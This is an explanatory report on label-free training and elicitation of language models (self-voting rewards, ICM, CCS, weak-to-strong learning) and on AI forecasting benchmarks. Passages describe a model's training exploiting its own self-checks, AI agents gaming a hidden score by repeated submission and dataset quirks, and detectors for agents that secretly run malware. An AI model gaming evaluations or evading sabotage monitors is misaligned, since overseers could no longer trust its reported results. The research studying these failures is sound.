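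Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue for studying how errors add up across problems rather than their effect on a single problem. A training step sums the changes computed from a whole batch of problems and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. In their measurements, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a problem came from that problem's own reward. A hundred updates of size 1 in unrelated directions add up to an update of about 10, but if each has a component of only 0.2 in a common direction, they add up to 20 in that direction. Updates from correct labels have such a common component, presumably because they all favour sound reasoning, while updates from wrong majority votes mostly point in unrelated directions and cancel.

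Across five models with up to 8 billion parameters, Wilson and colleagues estimated that, with a large enough batch, training on majority votes would change the model in almost exactly the same direction as training on correct answers. They also tested the effect of deliberately flipping some of the correct labels. Flipping 20% at random left the direction intact, with an estimated cosine of about 1 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). When they flipped 20% systematically, by a rule that favoured short wrong attempts over long correct ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% this way, it was negative, so training would have made the model worse.

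Correct labels still made a difference over a whole run. When Wilson and colleagues trained a 4B model on self-generated labels for 20 steps, the accuracy of its majority vote on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for training on correct answers. They expect self-generated labels to fail where many errors have a common source, such as a widespread misconception. Any bias towards success stories in accounts of restocking would be such a source, because a model's errors about different reefs would then tend in the same direction and not cancel out. Checking for this would require outcomes from some of those reefs.

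### Why small sets of problems held up

He and colleagues also trained the 1.7B model on random sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Accuracy held up with 128 problems or fewer, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. Too much repetition cannot explain the collapse, because each problem in the set of 32 came up 600 times and most problems in the largest set only once or twice. Small sets also changed the model less overall. He and colleagues suggest that the model memorised a few answers without altering its general behaviour. Once all its attempts at a problem agree, they earn equal rewards and the problem stops changing the model. With only 32 problems, this happens quickly.

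Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more exact account. Suppose there are N problems, each with two possible answers, and the model's leaning on problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The term uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects every problem and represents a shared influence, such as a tendency toward short answers or a particular number. The constant λ is the strength of this influence. Training on any problem contributes to v, but each uᵢ gets only 1/N of the training. As N grows, individual problems therefore take longer to settle, which gives a small shared bias more time to grow. If the bias grows large enough before they settle, every problem ends up with the same answer.

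In one set of simulations the threshold was about 536 problems, and halving λ would more than quadruple it. The model never collapsed, whatever the number of problems, when it started with at least 79% confidence in its preferred answer to every problem. Ding then trained a small neural network to judge which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. A version without the shared direction never collapsed, and adding one back restored the collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network, but Ding did not test a language model. Forecasts of which runs would collapse, based on the network's initial state, were right in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time.

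The account does help explain why test-time training often works, since many test sets are small. When He and colleagues trained their model on the 40 problems of a single competition, its accuracy rose and then levelled off. The charity's hundred proposals would also be a small set, which might protect the model's general abilities but would not correct any majority answers about the proposals that are wrong.

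### Larger models and other subjects

Increasing model size did not delay collapse in He and colleagues' comparisons. A 4B model collapsed sooner than a 1.7B model, and an 8B model collapsed about 40 steps before a 3B model of the same family. Zuo and colleagues raised a 32B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.8% to 83.2%, but they trained on small sets for a limited time, so the two results are compatible. All of these models are far smaller than today's leading systems.

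The model's earlier training had a more consistent effect. In both the Qwen and the Llama families, versions that had learned from worked examples lasted longer before collapsing than their base models did. So intrinsic rewards seem safest when a model is already fairly competent. Most of the evidence for them comes from maths, where answers are short and easy to compare. Wilson and colleagues list *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) among several studies that found collapse, so the problem also occurs in programming.

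Other recent work tries to make the votes more reliable. *Dual Consensus* (2026) adds a second, exploratory round of attempts before choosing the label. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if agreement is strong, and marks some answers as wrong. Both methods still depend on the same model's attempts, so a mistake that appears in nearly all of them could go undetected. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers lack a general theory of when majority labels are reliable.

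### Rewards from outside the model

Some rewards require neither human labels nor the model's own evaluation of its answers. A computer can run a model's program against tests, verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, or check a proposed formula for an integral numerically at many points. Checking these answers takes little compute, even when producing them is very hard. AlphaProof, a system that learns to prove theorems, trained on millions of problems this way.

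These checks give objective feedback because the result depends on what the program does or on the rules of logic. A program that crashes fails even if the model was confident in it, and a proof checker applies the same rules however capable the model becomes. But a faulty program can still pass incomplete tests, and a valid proof may prove a formal statement that mistranslates the original question.

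Outside checks can also correct a vote for a wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a tool that checks candidate answers, and gives an example in which the tool overturns a popular wrong answer that plain voting would have reinforced.

He and colleagues tried a less resource-intensive version in which the model checks its own work. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, then judge in a separate step whether each expression met the rules. Accuracy rose much further than with an entropy reward. After about 200 steps, the model's judgements became less accurate as training began to exploit their weaknesses, but they later recovered. The base model succeeded with only one of two sets of checking instructions, while a version trained further to follow instructions succeeded with both and ended above 80% accuracy.

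He et al. class this as an external reward, but it is also intrinsic in that the model's own output supplies the score. It probably worked because the model could check an expression's arithmetic much more reliably than it could find an expression. For the reef, a computer simulation of the restocked site could reward proposals automatically, but its feedback would be objective only to the extent that it correctly predicted how corals behave in warmer water.

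## Experiments on drawing out correct judgements without labels, or with easy ones only

Training on agreement or confidence mostly strengthens the answers a model already prefers. Another line of work tries to find and use knowledge that the model's answers may not reflect. The hypothesis is that pretraining has already taught the model what it needs to tell true claims from false ones. For example, the model may have had to learn which claims about coral are true to predict what marine biologists write, even if its own answers repeat a typical writer's mistakes.

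*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) gives some reason to take the hypothesis seriously. When a Llama base model was asked whether solutions to school maths problems were correct, it was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. After training on labels it had generated itself, it was right 77% of the time. Those labels came from the model and a simple rule of logic, so the model presumably had most of the ability before this training.

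### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each yes-or-no question into two inputs, such as "Can this coral survive at 32°C? Yes" and the same question with "No", and records the model's internal activations for both. It then subtracts the average activation across all "Yes" inputs from the activation for each "Yes" input, and does the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes only from the last word.

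CCS then trains a probe, which gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is. Training minimises the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Neither term depends on the right answer. The first is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory statements. The second penalises a probe that gives 50% to everything. The loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for two probabilities of 0.5, and 1.45 for two of 0.9.

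Properties other than truth can also give a low score. If each prompt mentions a professor's opinion about the coral, for example, the professor will agree with only one version of the claim, so a probe that detects agreement can do as well as one that detects truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that CCS can fail in this way. The formula also gives the same result if p⁺ and p⁻ are swapped. A probe that separates true claims from false ones may therefore give the false ones high outputs, so someone has to decide whether high or low outputs mean "true".

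### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues' method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a whole set of labels that fit together. It measures fit mainly by mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples).

Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. To calculate one term, ICM puts the other examples and their labels into the model's prompt and measures the probability the model assigns to yᵢ. If the labels all follow one concept that the model has learned, each is easy to predict from the rest.

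Suppose there are four claims. If their labels follow a familiar concept and each label has a probability of 0.9, the labelling's mutual predictability is 4 × log 0.9 = −0.42. A haphazard labelling, in which each label has a probability of 0.5, scores −2.77. But marking every claim "true" also makes the labels easy to predict. If each label then has a probability of 0.95, the score is −0.21, the best of the three.

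ICM therefore adds a simple check of logical consistency. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right, and if response A is better than response B, then B can't be better than A. The full score is

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D),

where I(D) counts contradictions and α sets the balance, starting at 50. With that weight, the penalty alone may be too small. In the example, the sensible labelling scores 50 × (−0.42) = −21, while "true" everywhere scores about −10 before the penalty, and four contradictions would only bring it down to −14. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score did leave many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

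The search starts with eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, ICM picks an example, which may be new or already labelled, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labels. If this creates a contradiction, ICM tries each consistent way of labelling the pair and keeps the one with the highest score. It accepts the change if U rises. If U falls by d, it accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and declines. It accepts a fall of 1 about 90% of the time at first and 46% of the time by the thousandth step. Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from settling too soon on a poor set of labels. On average, ICM took two to four steps per example.

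The finished labels then serve as training data. The table gives accuracy on new examples after fine-tuning Llama models on different labels.

| Task | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (one person's labels) |
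| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

CCS reached 67%, 63% and 53% on the first three tasks, even though Wen and colleagues reported its best result across all layers of the model and both ends of the scale.

The blog task comes closest to a problem that people cannot label well. Five annotators judged which of two posts a man had written, and on 100 test pairs they were right 60% of the time. ICM got about 80% accuracy from a model without using their judgements or the true answers. Both accuracies could be measured only because the bloggers had reported their gender.

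Wen and colleagues also tried the approach at commercial scale. They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with a faster version of ICM, which splits the data into parts, fine-tunes the model on all but one part and relabels the part left out. They trained a reward model, which scores responses, on these labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human preference labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. These scores measure how highly another reward model from the same company rated the responses, so they don't establish that the two assistants were equally accurate.

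Wen and colleagues designed one test to fail. They made pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, defined that poem as the better one, and told the model only to judge which was better. ICM performed no better than chance, because pretraining wouldn't lead a model to connect a poem's quality with the sun. They conclude that the method can't draw out a concept unless it is salient to the model, meaning that the model readily uses it to organise such examples. For the reef, the relevant concept would be "succeeds after thirty years in warmer water". If the corpus contains too little to determine which methods succeed, searching through the model's labels can't supply the missing information.

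### How much the benchmarks demand

Simpler methods do almost as well on the same tasks. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) first put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. Depending on the task, this closed 53–93% of the performance gap between asking the model directly and prompting it with many correctly labelled examples. The examples seem to help by showing the model what the task is, even when their labels are wrong.

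A second method, bootstrapping, uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next. With a step that removes contradictions, it recovered 83–100% of the gap, or 91–99% when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the resulting labels. This supports the view that the model already had most of the ability. It also means matching correct labels on these benchmarks is not a demanding test of ICM in particular.

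The TruthfulQA result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the consistency rule relied on the correct labels. It grouped the answers to each question by whether they were really true, and every answer in a group had to receive the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are four of the wrong answers. Once a model recognises one of them as wrong, the rule gives the other three the correct label too, even if the model couldn't have judged them separately. The rules for the other three tasks don't have this problem.

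Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings, the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy reached 65% and then fell to 60%. The researchers could identify these peaks only because they had the correct answers.

Parity also depended on the amount of data. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. A model probably learns something new from large numbers of correct labels, which it cannot do from its own labels.

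*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that helps to explain both the successes and the sun poems. In this theory, ICM and bootstrapping both maximise, exactly or approximately, the joint likelihood of a model's outputs under the pretrained model. This is equivalent to finding the set of outputs with the shortest description in a code based on the pretrained model. True answers have a short description if the model has learned a clear concept of truth, but answers that fit another concept, such as "sounds like a liberal" or "agrees with the professor", may have one too. The objective does not favour truth over a concept with a shorter description.

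### Training on easy examples

In easy-to-hard generalization, training on trusted labels for a related but easier task might teach the model which concept to use. The charity could train the model on reefs whose fate was settled within two years, then ask it about a reef whose fate will take thirty years to settle.

Early results were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions, according to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) got mixed results with models that produce answers, but found that reward models, which only judge answers, could generalise from easy problems to hard ones.

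Kordi and colleagues suspected that part of this success came from how people rate difficulty. They used a formula from educational testing,

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of being right, and when ability is one unit higher, it has a 73% chance. They estimated the difficulties of questions in six datasets from the published results of more than 4,000 models on each. These estimates had little to do with human ratings. The number of reasoning steps a problem requires had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in one maths dataset and −0.08 in another. A set of questions that people call hard can therefore contain many that are easy for a model, which would make easy-to-hard training look better than it is.

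They then sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth did well on other easy questions, but its performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the range. When the gap was large, training sometimes made a model less accurate.

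These results weaken the early claims but don't quite contradict them. Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model before training, whereas Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training. If hard training data would not have helped either, both findings can be true. Some of Kordi and colleagues' training sets were also tiny. Each level of the ARC science set held 117 questions, and training on them brought almost no gain even at neighbouring levels, so the difficulty gap can't be the main cause of the poor transfer on that set. Their models also had to produce answers, and learning to recognise right answers may transfer further, as it did for Sun and colleagues' reward models.

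The charity would still have to ask whether its easy cases are easy for the model and how much they differ from the hard one. It could estimate the first from graded questions, but it would have to rely on judgement for the second, because the hard case is a reef with no known answer.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

People can sometimes label hard cases, only badly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this situation by replacing the people with a small, weak model. They trained a strong model on the weak model's labels and measured how much of the difference between them it made up. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

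PGR = (strong on weak labels − weak) / (strong on correct labels − weak).

If the weak model is 60% accurate, and the strong one reaches 70% with the weak model's labels and 80% with correct ones, the PGR is 0.5. Weak-to-strong generalization is a PGR above zero, which means that the student outperforms its teacher. This can happen if the teacher's errors are effectively noise to the student while its correct labels fit a concept that the student already has. For a similar reason, Goldberg's statistical models outperformed the clinicians they imitated.

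These experiments usually train the weak teacher and the strong student on data from the same distribution. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used different distributions. They trained a weak model on ordinary photographs, then had it label photographs with 19 kinds of damage, such as noise or blur, for a strong model to learn from. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the strong model was less accurate than its teacher. The charity's experts would be in the teacher's position if they had spent their careers on cooler reefs and then labelled proposals for warmer water.

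Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, trains a strong model on labels from several weak ones. The strong model starts with examples on which all the weak models agree, then learns how much weight to give each of them. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate weak model, even though it had no correct labels. Across unfamiliar tasks, RAVEN beat the best alternative by more than 30%. But its first step assumes that labels on which all the weak models agree are mostly right, and models that share a mistaken belief about reefs would also agree.

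Feedback from hidden labels can make this kind of method look much more reliable than it would be without that feedback. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents, which found a method with a PGR of 0.97 within five days. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn the score each time. Some of what they found was specific to the datasets. In the maths task, for instance, they found that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually right, so they could pick it without help from the teacher. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 in a commercial setting, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish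 from chance.

### Stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard benchmarks leave out difficulties that would arise in real use. In the benchmarks, truth tends to be the most salient feature, right and wrong examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties and used them to test methods on two Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The methods included bootstrapping (a stand-in for ICM that takes less compute), CCS, and a probe that uses the direction along which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). They also tested an easy-to-hard probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

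The first dataset paired a right and a wrong solution to each maths problem. When Canavan and colleagues added a sentence in which a professor endorses one of the two answers, picked at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one of the solutions had extra exclamation marks and question marks, and less than 2 when the tense was changed. The researchers think the professor's endorsement lowered accuracy more because agreement with an authority is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

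The same thing happened with features that nobody had planted. One dataset contains statements by politicians and others from a fact-checking website, each with a rating for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method sorted the statements by political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, all the methods except combinations of many PCA probes still matched the political labels better than the factual ones. When the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, all the methods except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. In the reef case, a method might sort proposals by whether they come from famous institutes instead of whether they will work.

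**Training sets with few or no malicious examples.** Someone who wants to detect sabotage by a computer program will mostly have examples of harmless behaviour. Canavan and colleagues tested detection methods on sequences of ten commands from AI agents. Some sequences secretly downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75 at telling malicious sequences from safe ones.

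The easy-to-hard probe does not use those sequences, so their imbalance could not affect it. It reached 0.87 on the 70B model, even though it had learned from comparisons of numbers. On the 8B model it reached only 0.67, compared with 0.75 for CCS with a balanced training set. Any method's score may partly reflect an accident of the data, because a weaker model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones.

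Imbalanced training data did not always hurt performance. On the maths solutions, CCS and the PCA probe did about as well as with balanced data, or better, when every training example was wrong, but clearly worse when every example was right. Canavan and colleagues had expected both extremes to hurt performance and call the first result surprising. The charity's archive would probably resemble the second case, since people write up more successes than failures.

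**Questions without a definite answer.** The last dataset mixed the maths solutions with political claims about what society ought to do, which have no agreed answer key. Ideally, a method would give very high scores to right solutions, very low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²],

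where G is the set of scores for maths, P the set for politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. If maths scores are all 1 or −1, in equal numbers, and political scores are all 0, the result is 100%. If both sets are evenly split between 1 and −1, it is 50%.

Some methods had AUROCs above 0.8 on the maths, but no method without labels for the task exceeded 60% on relative confidence. These methods assigned similar confidence to contested political claims and to arithmetic. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, describes two ways this happened. Some methods had simply learned to tell maths from politics. Bootstrapping treated the political claims as ordinary factual questions and marked all the liberal ones correct.

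### Labels in the evaluation, and partial remedies

The results for the unsupervised probes look better than they would have without labels. CCS and PCA don't determine which end of their scale means "true", so Canavan and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues before them, used labels to choose the end that gave the higher AUROC. A probe that ranks false claims above true ones 80% of the time has an AUROC of 0.2, and this choice turns it into 0.8. The researchers also picked which layer of the model to read by seeing where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems.

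Finding the direction of the scale takes only a few labelled cases. If a probe separates true claims from false ones with 80% accuracy but doesn't show which side is true, one labelled case identifies the direction with 80% reliability, and a majority of three does so with about 90%. One of the AI agents' methods used the weak teacher's labels for this, choosing the direction that agreed with most of them. But a few cases can't establish that the probe has found truth, because a probe that detects famous institutes might also get three reefs right.

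Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of making the methods more robust. First, they trained a probe on CCS's objective and the easy labels together, hoping that the unlabelled examples would show which concepts matter for the task and the easy labels would rule out irrelevant ones. Second, they combined 128 or 256 probes, in case at least some had found the right concept. In one version, each probe counts for or against depending on whether it agrees with the majority so far. In another, each probe's weight depends on how well it does on the easy examples, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5.

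Both helped in some cases. Combined PCA probes avoided the political distraction in the fact-checking data but not the toxicity distraction in the online comments, and no version did well in every case. The majority version can't be expected to help when most of the probes track the same wrong feature.

Canavan and colleagues describe several limits of their experiments. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model or learn from a weaker teacher. Mixing arithmetic with political statements is unrealistic, and it let some methods easily separate the two sources. Rebalancing the training set using the model's own rough labels might also help. Every method had to judge each claim without written reasoning, and the models are much weaker than the leading ones of 2026. A stronger model might represent truth more clearly, as the easy-to-hard probe's better result on the 70B model suggests,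 but it might also represent people's political views more clearly.

### Silent failure

Canavan and colleagues' broadest concern is that these methods can fail without any visible sign. On the fact-checking data, the methods sorted statements into two groups in a way that made sense but was wrong, which the researchers knew only because someone had already checked the facts. Answer keys were also needed to tell ICM's successes from its failures. Its labels were 80% accurate on the blog posts and 46% accurate on the Alpaca responses, but without answer keys, both sets would simply have looked complete and free of contradictions.

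Unsupervised methods are most useful where no answer key exists, but without one nobody would notice if they failed. The charity could look for particular distractions, for example by checking whether the model gives favourable labels mainly to famous institutes. A strong association would be a warning, although famous institutes may also be better at restocking reefs.

Canavan and colleagues recommend testing methods on labelled datasets that contain the difficulties of the intended use. The charity could take old proposals with known outcomes, add an expert's endorsement to half of them at random, remove most of the failures from the training set and see whether a method still picks out the reefs that recovered. This would eliminate many bad methods. But a method could pass and still meet an unforeseen difficulty in real use, as the researchers say of their own datasets.

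## Forecasts of world events, scored when the outcome is known

Researchers who test a model on settled questions have trouble ruling out that the answers were in its training data. Forecasts avoid this problem because the outcome isn't known yet. A model can't have memorised who will win next year's election, but researchers can record its forecast now and score it afterwards. Metaculus (2026), which runs a public forecasting platform, gives this as the reason its tests of AI forecasters resist contamination. At the time of the forecast, the model has no more feedback than the charity's model does. The events may still be of a familiar kind, though, such as next month's petrol price, since the training data contain thousands of similar examples.

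The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues tested human judgement this way, in tournaments where volunteers gave probabilities for world events. Volunteers with consistently good records became known as superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. AI systems are now usually compared with superforecasters.

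### ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Each round has 500 questions. Half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices. Developers may give their systems web search and extra data, or combine several models.

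The human standard comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have answered other questions since then, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, explains how this works for market questions. ForecastBench takes a forecast's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due. (The price is the probability that the market or platform gives the event.)

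Suppose the market gives an event a 70% chance, a model gives it 80%, and the event happens. The model's adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, and a negative score means the model beat the market. If the event doesn't happen, the adjusted score is 0.64 − 0.49 = +0.15. If 70% is the right probability, the average is 0.7 × (−0.05) + 0.3 × 0.15 = +0.01, so moving away from a correct market probability makes the score worse on average.

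ForecastBench then converts the average adjusted score, d, to a scale on which 100 is perfect:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(d + C)).

C is the market's average Brier score over all the market questions, which was about 0.077 in August 2026. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, and the market had 0.100, on the 57 market questions from their round that had resolved by then. Their d is therefore −0.017, which gives an index of about 75.6. The table compares this with other forecasts of market questions.

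| Forecast | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi, the top AI system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Market price that forecasters saw, ten days older | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with that price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without it | 51.5 |

Cassi's lead could easily be due to chance. On ForecastBench as a whole, the Forecasting Research Institute could not reject the hypothesis that Cassi and the superforecasters are equally accurate (p = 0.41). For the leading systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better. In July the superforecasters still led the overall table with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod, a company whose own model scored 67.7. The median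 forecast from members of the public, who also took part in 2024, had already dropped to 22nd place by October 2025.

### What the market price contributes

The last two rows of the table matter most for the charity. Without a market price, ForecastBench's own models did little better than answering 50% to every question, which scores about 50. With the price, they did much better, but still worse than if they had copied it. These were standard models without the tools and scaffolding of the leading entries, so the comparison doesn't establish how Cassi would do without a price.

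Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price available to them, and none did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. Cassi and the superforecasters each beat the price when tested separately. Dominus considers it fair to test them separately because other people had singled them out beforehand.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, responds to the parity claim. It points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices included in its prompts. It also cites a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market while relying heavily on trackers of market expectations.

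A close match with the price does not prove copying, since two good forecasters should often agree. The superforecasters could see prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasons. Using a good crowd forecast is sensible when one exists, but no market has priced the reef proposal. A system that forecasts well by making small corrections to a crowd's estimate may do much worse without that estimate.

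Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It says teams consistently did better than individuals in randomised experiments from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison with 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

### Bots against professionals

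Metaculus avoids the old human baseline by giving people and AI systems (bots) the same questions at nearly the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records, had three days for each of 99 questions and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of ten bots. It picked those bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the 99 could not affect the choice.

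For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

using the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score −15.4. A score of zero means a tie. The last column of the table converts each season's average score back into a ratio of probabilities. The summer figures come from the Metaculus engineer Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

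| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability as a share of professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have been about 5% better by this measure, or the bots about 2% better. The bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on the rest, although the samples were small. In summer, four individual professionals beat every bot.

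Adding more bots to the team did not help. In summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. A large group can cancel out its members' random errors, but it also gives more weight to weak forecasters.

These scores measure relative accuracy, not calibration. A bot could match the professionals and still be overconfident.

### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AIs took the top two places. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

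The two summer results don't conflict, because the Cup is a different contest from the one against the professionals. It had hundreds of entrants, and the people among them were not necessarily the best in the world. Its questions, on matters such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, all had answers due within about four months. The most points went to entrants whose forecasts stayed closest to the outcome for the longest time. This rewards revising forecasts promptly as news comes in, which a bot can do day and night. The Cup therefore measures both the quality of an entrant's first judgement and how well it keeps up with events.

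Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that each season has about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part. Humans had taken the top two places in spring. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Liang's bot was also leading a separate AI-only contest when it won the Cup, so its success is less likely to be luck.

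### Learning from resolved questions

Once a question resolves, developers can train a model on it. The model gets objective feedback on past events, and the developers hope what it learns will apply to new ones. Turtel and colleagues (2025) did this with outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which a model forecasts old questions using information from before the event, and its reward depends on what happened. One suitable reward is 1 minus the forecast's Brier score, which favours honest probabilities over claims of certainty, as in CALIBER.

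The feedback on a single event can still mislead. When an event with a 70% chance fails to happen, a poor forecast of 20% scores better (0.96) than a forecast of 70% (0.51). These errors average out over many unrelated questions, but not over a hundred questions whose answers all depend on the same war. A model trained on those hundred questions might learn from a single crisis that oil prices usually rise.

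Developers also replay past events without retraining the model. According to the Hindustan Times, they give a system a snapshot of old data, change its instructions and see how its forecasts would have differed. They can repeat this as often as they like because the program, unlike a person, can be run without any memory of earlier attempts. But if they try enough instructions, some will fit those events by chance, so the final version needs to be tested on events that weren't used to choose it.

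### Old questions and leaked answers

Scoring forecasts of past events is called backtesting. It saves months of waiting, but the answers can leak into the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) discusses this problem. A model may have trained on reports of the event, or a web search may return a page updated after it. Saving a copy of the relevant web pages when the question is written prevents leaks through search but not through training.

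The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects questions of the form "Will this reef bleach before 2040?" and keeps only those that have already resolved. The answers must all be yes, because no question can resolve to no until 2040. A model that always predicted bleaching would get a perfect score.

Questions can also be too easy. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Any sensible forecaster gets an excellent Brier score on these questions. Subtracting the market's score removes most of this advantage, but the questions still leave little room to show better judgement than the market's.

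### Longer horizons and different questions

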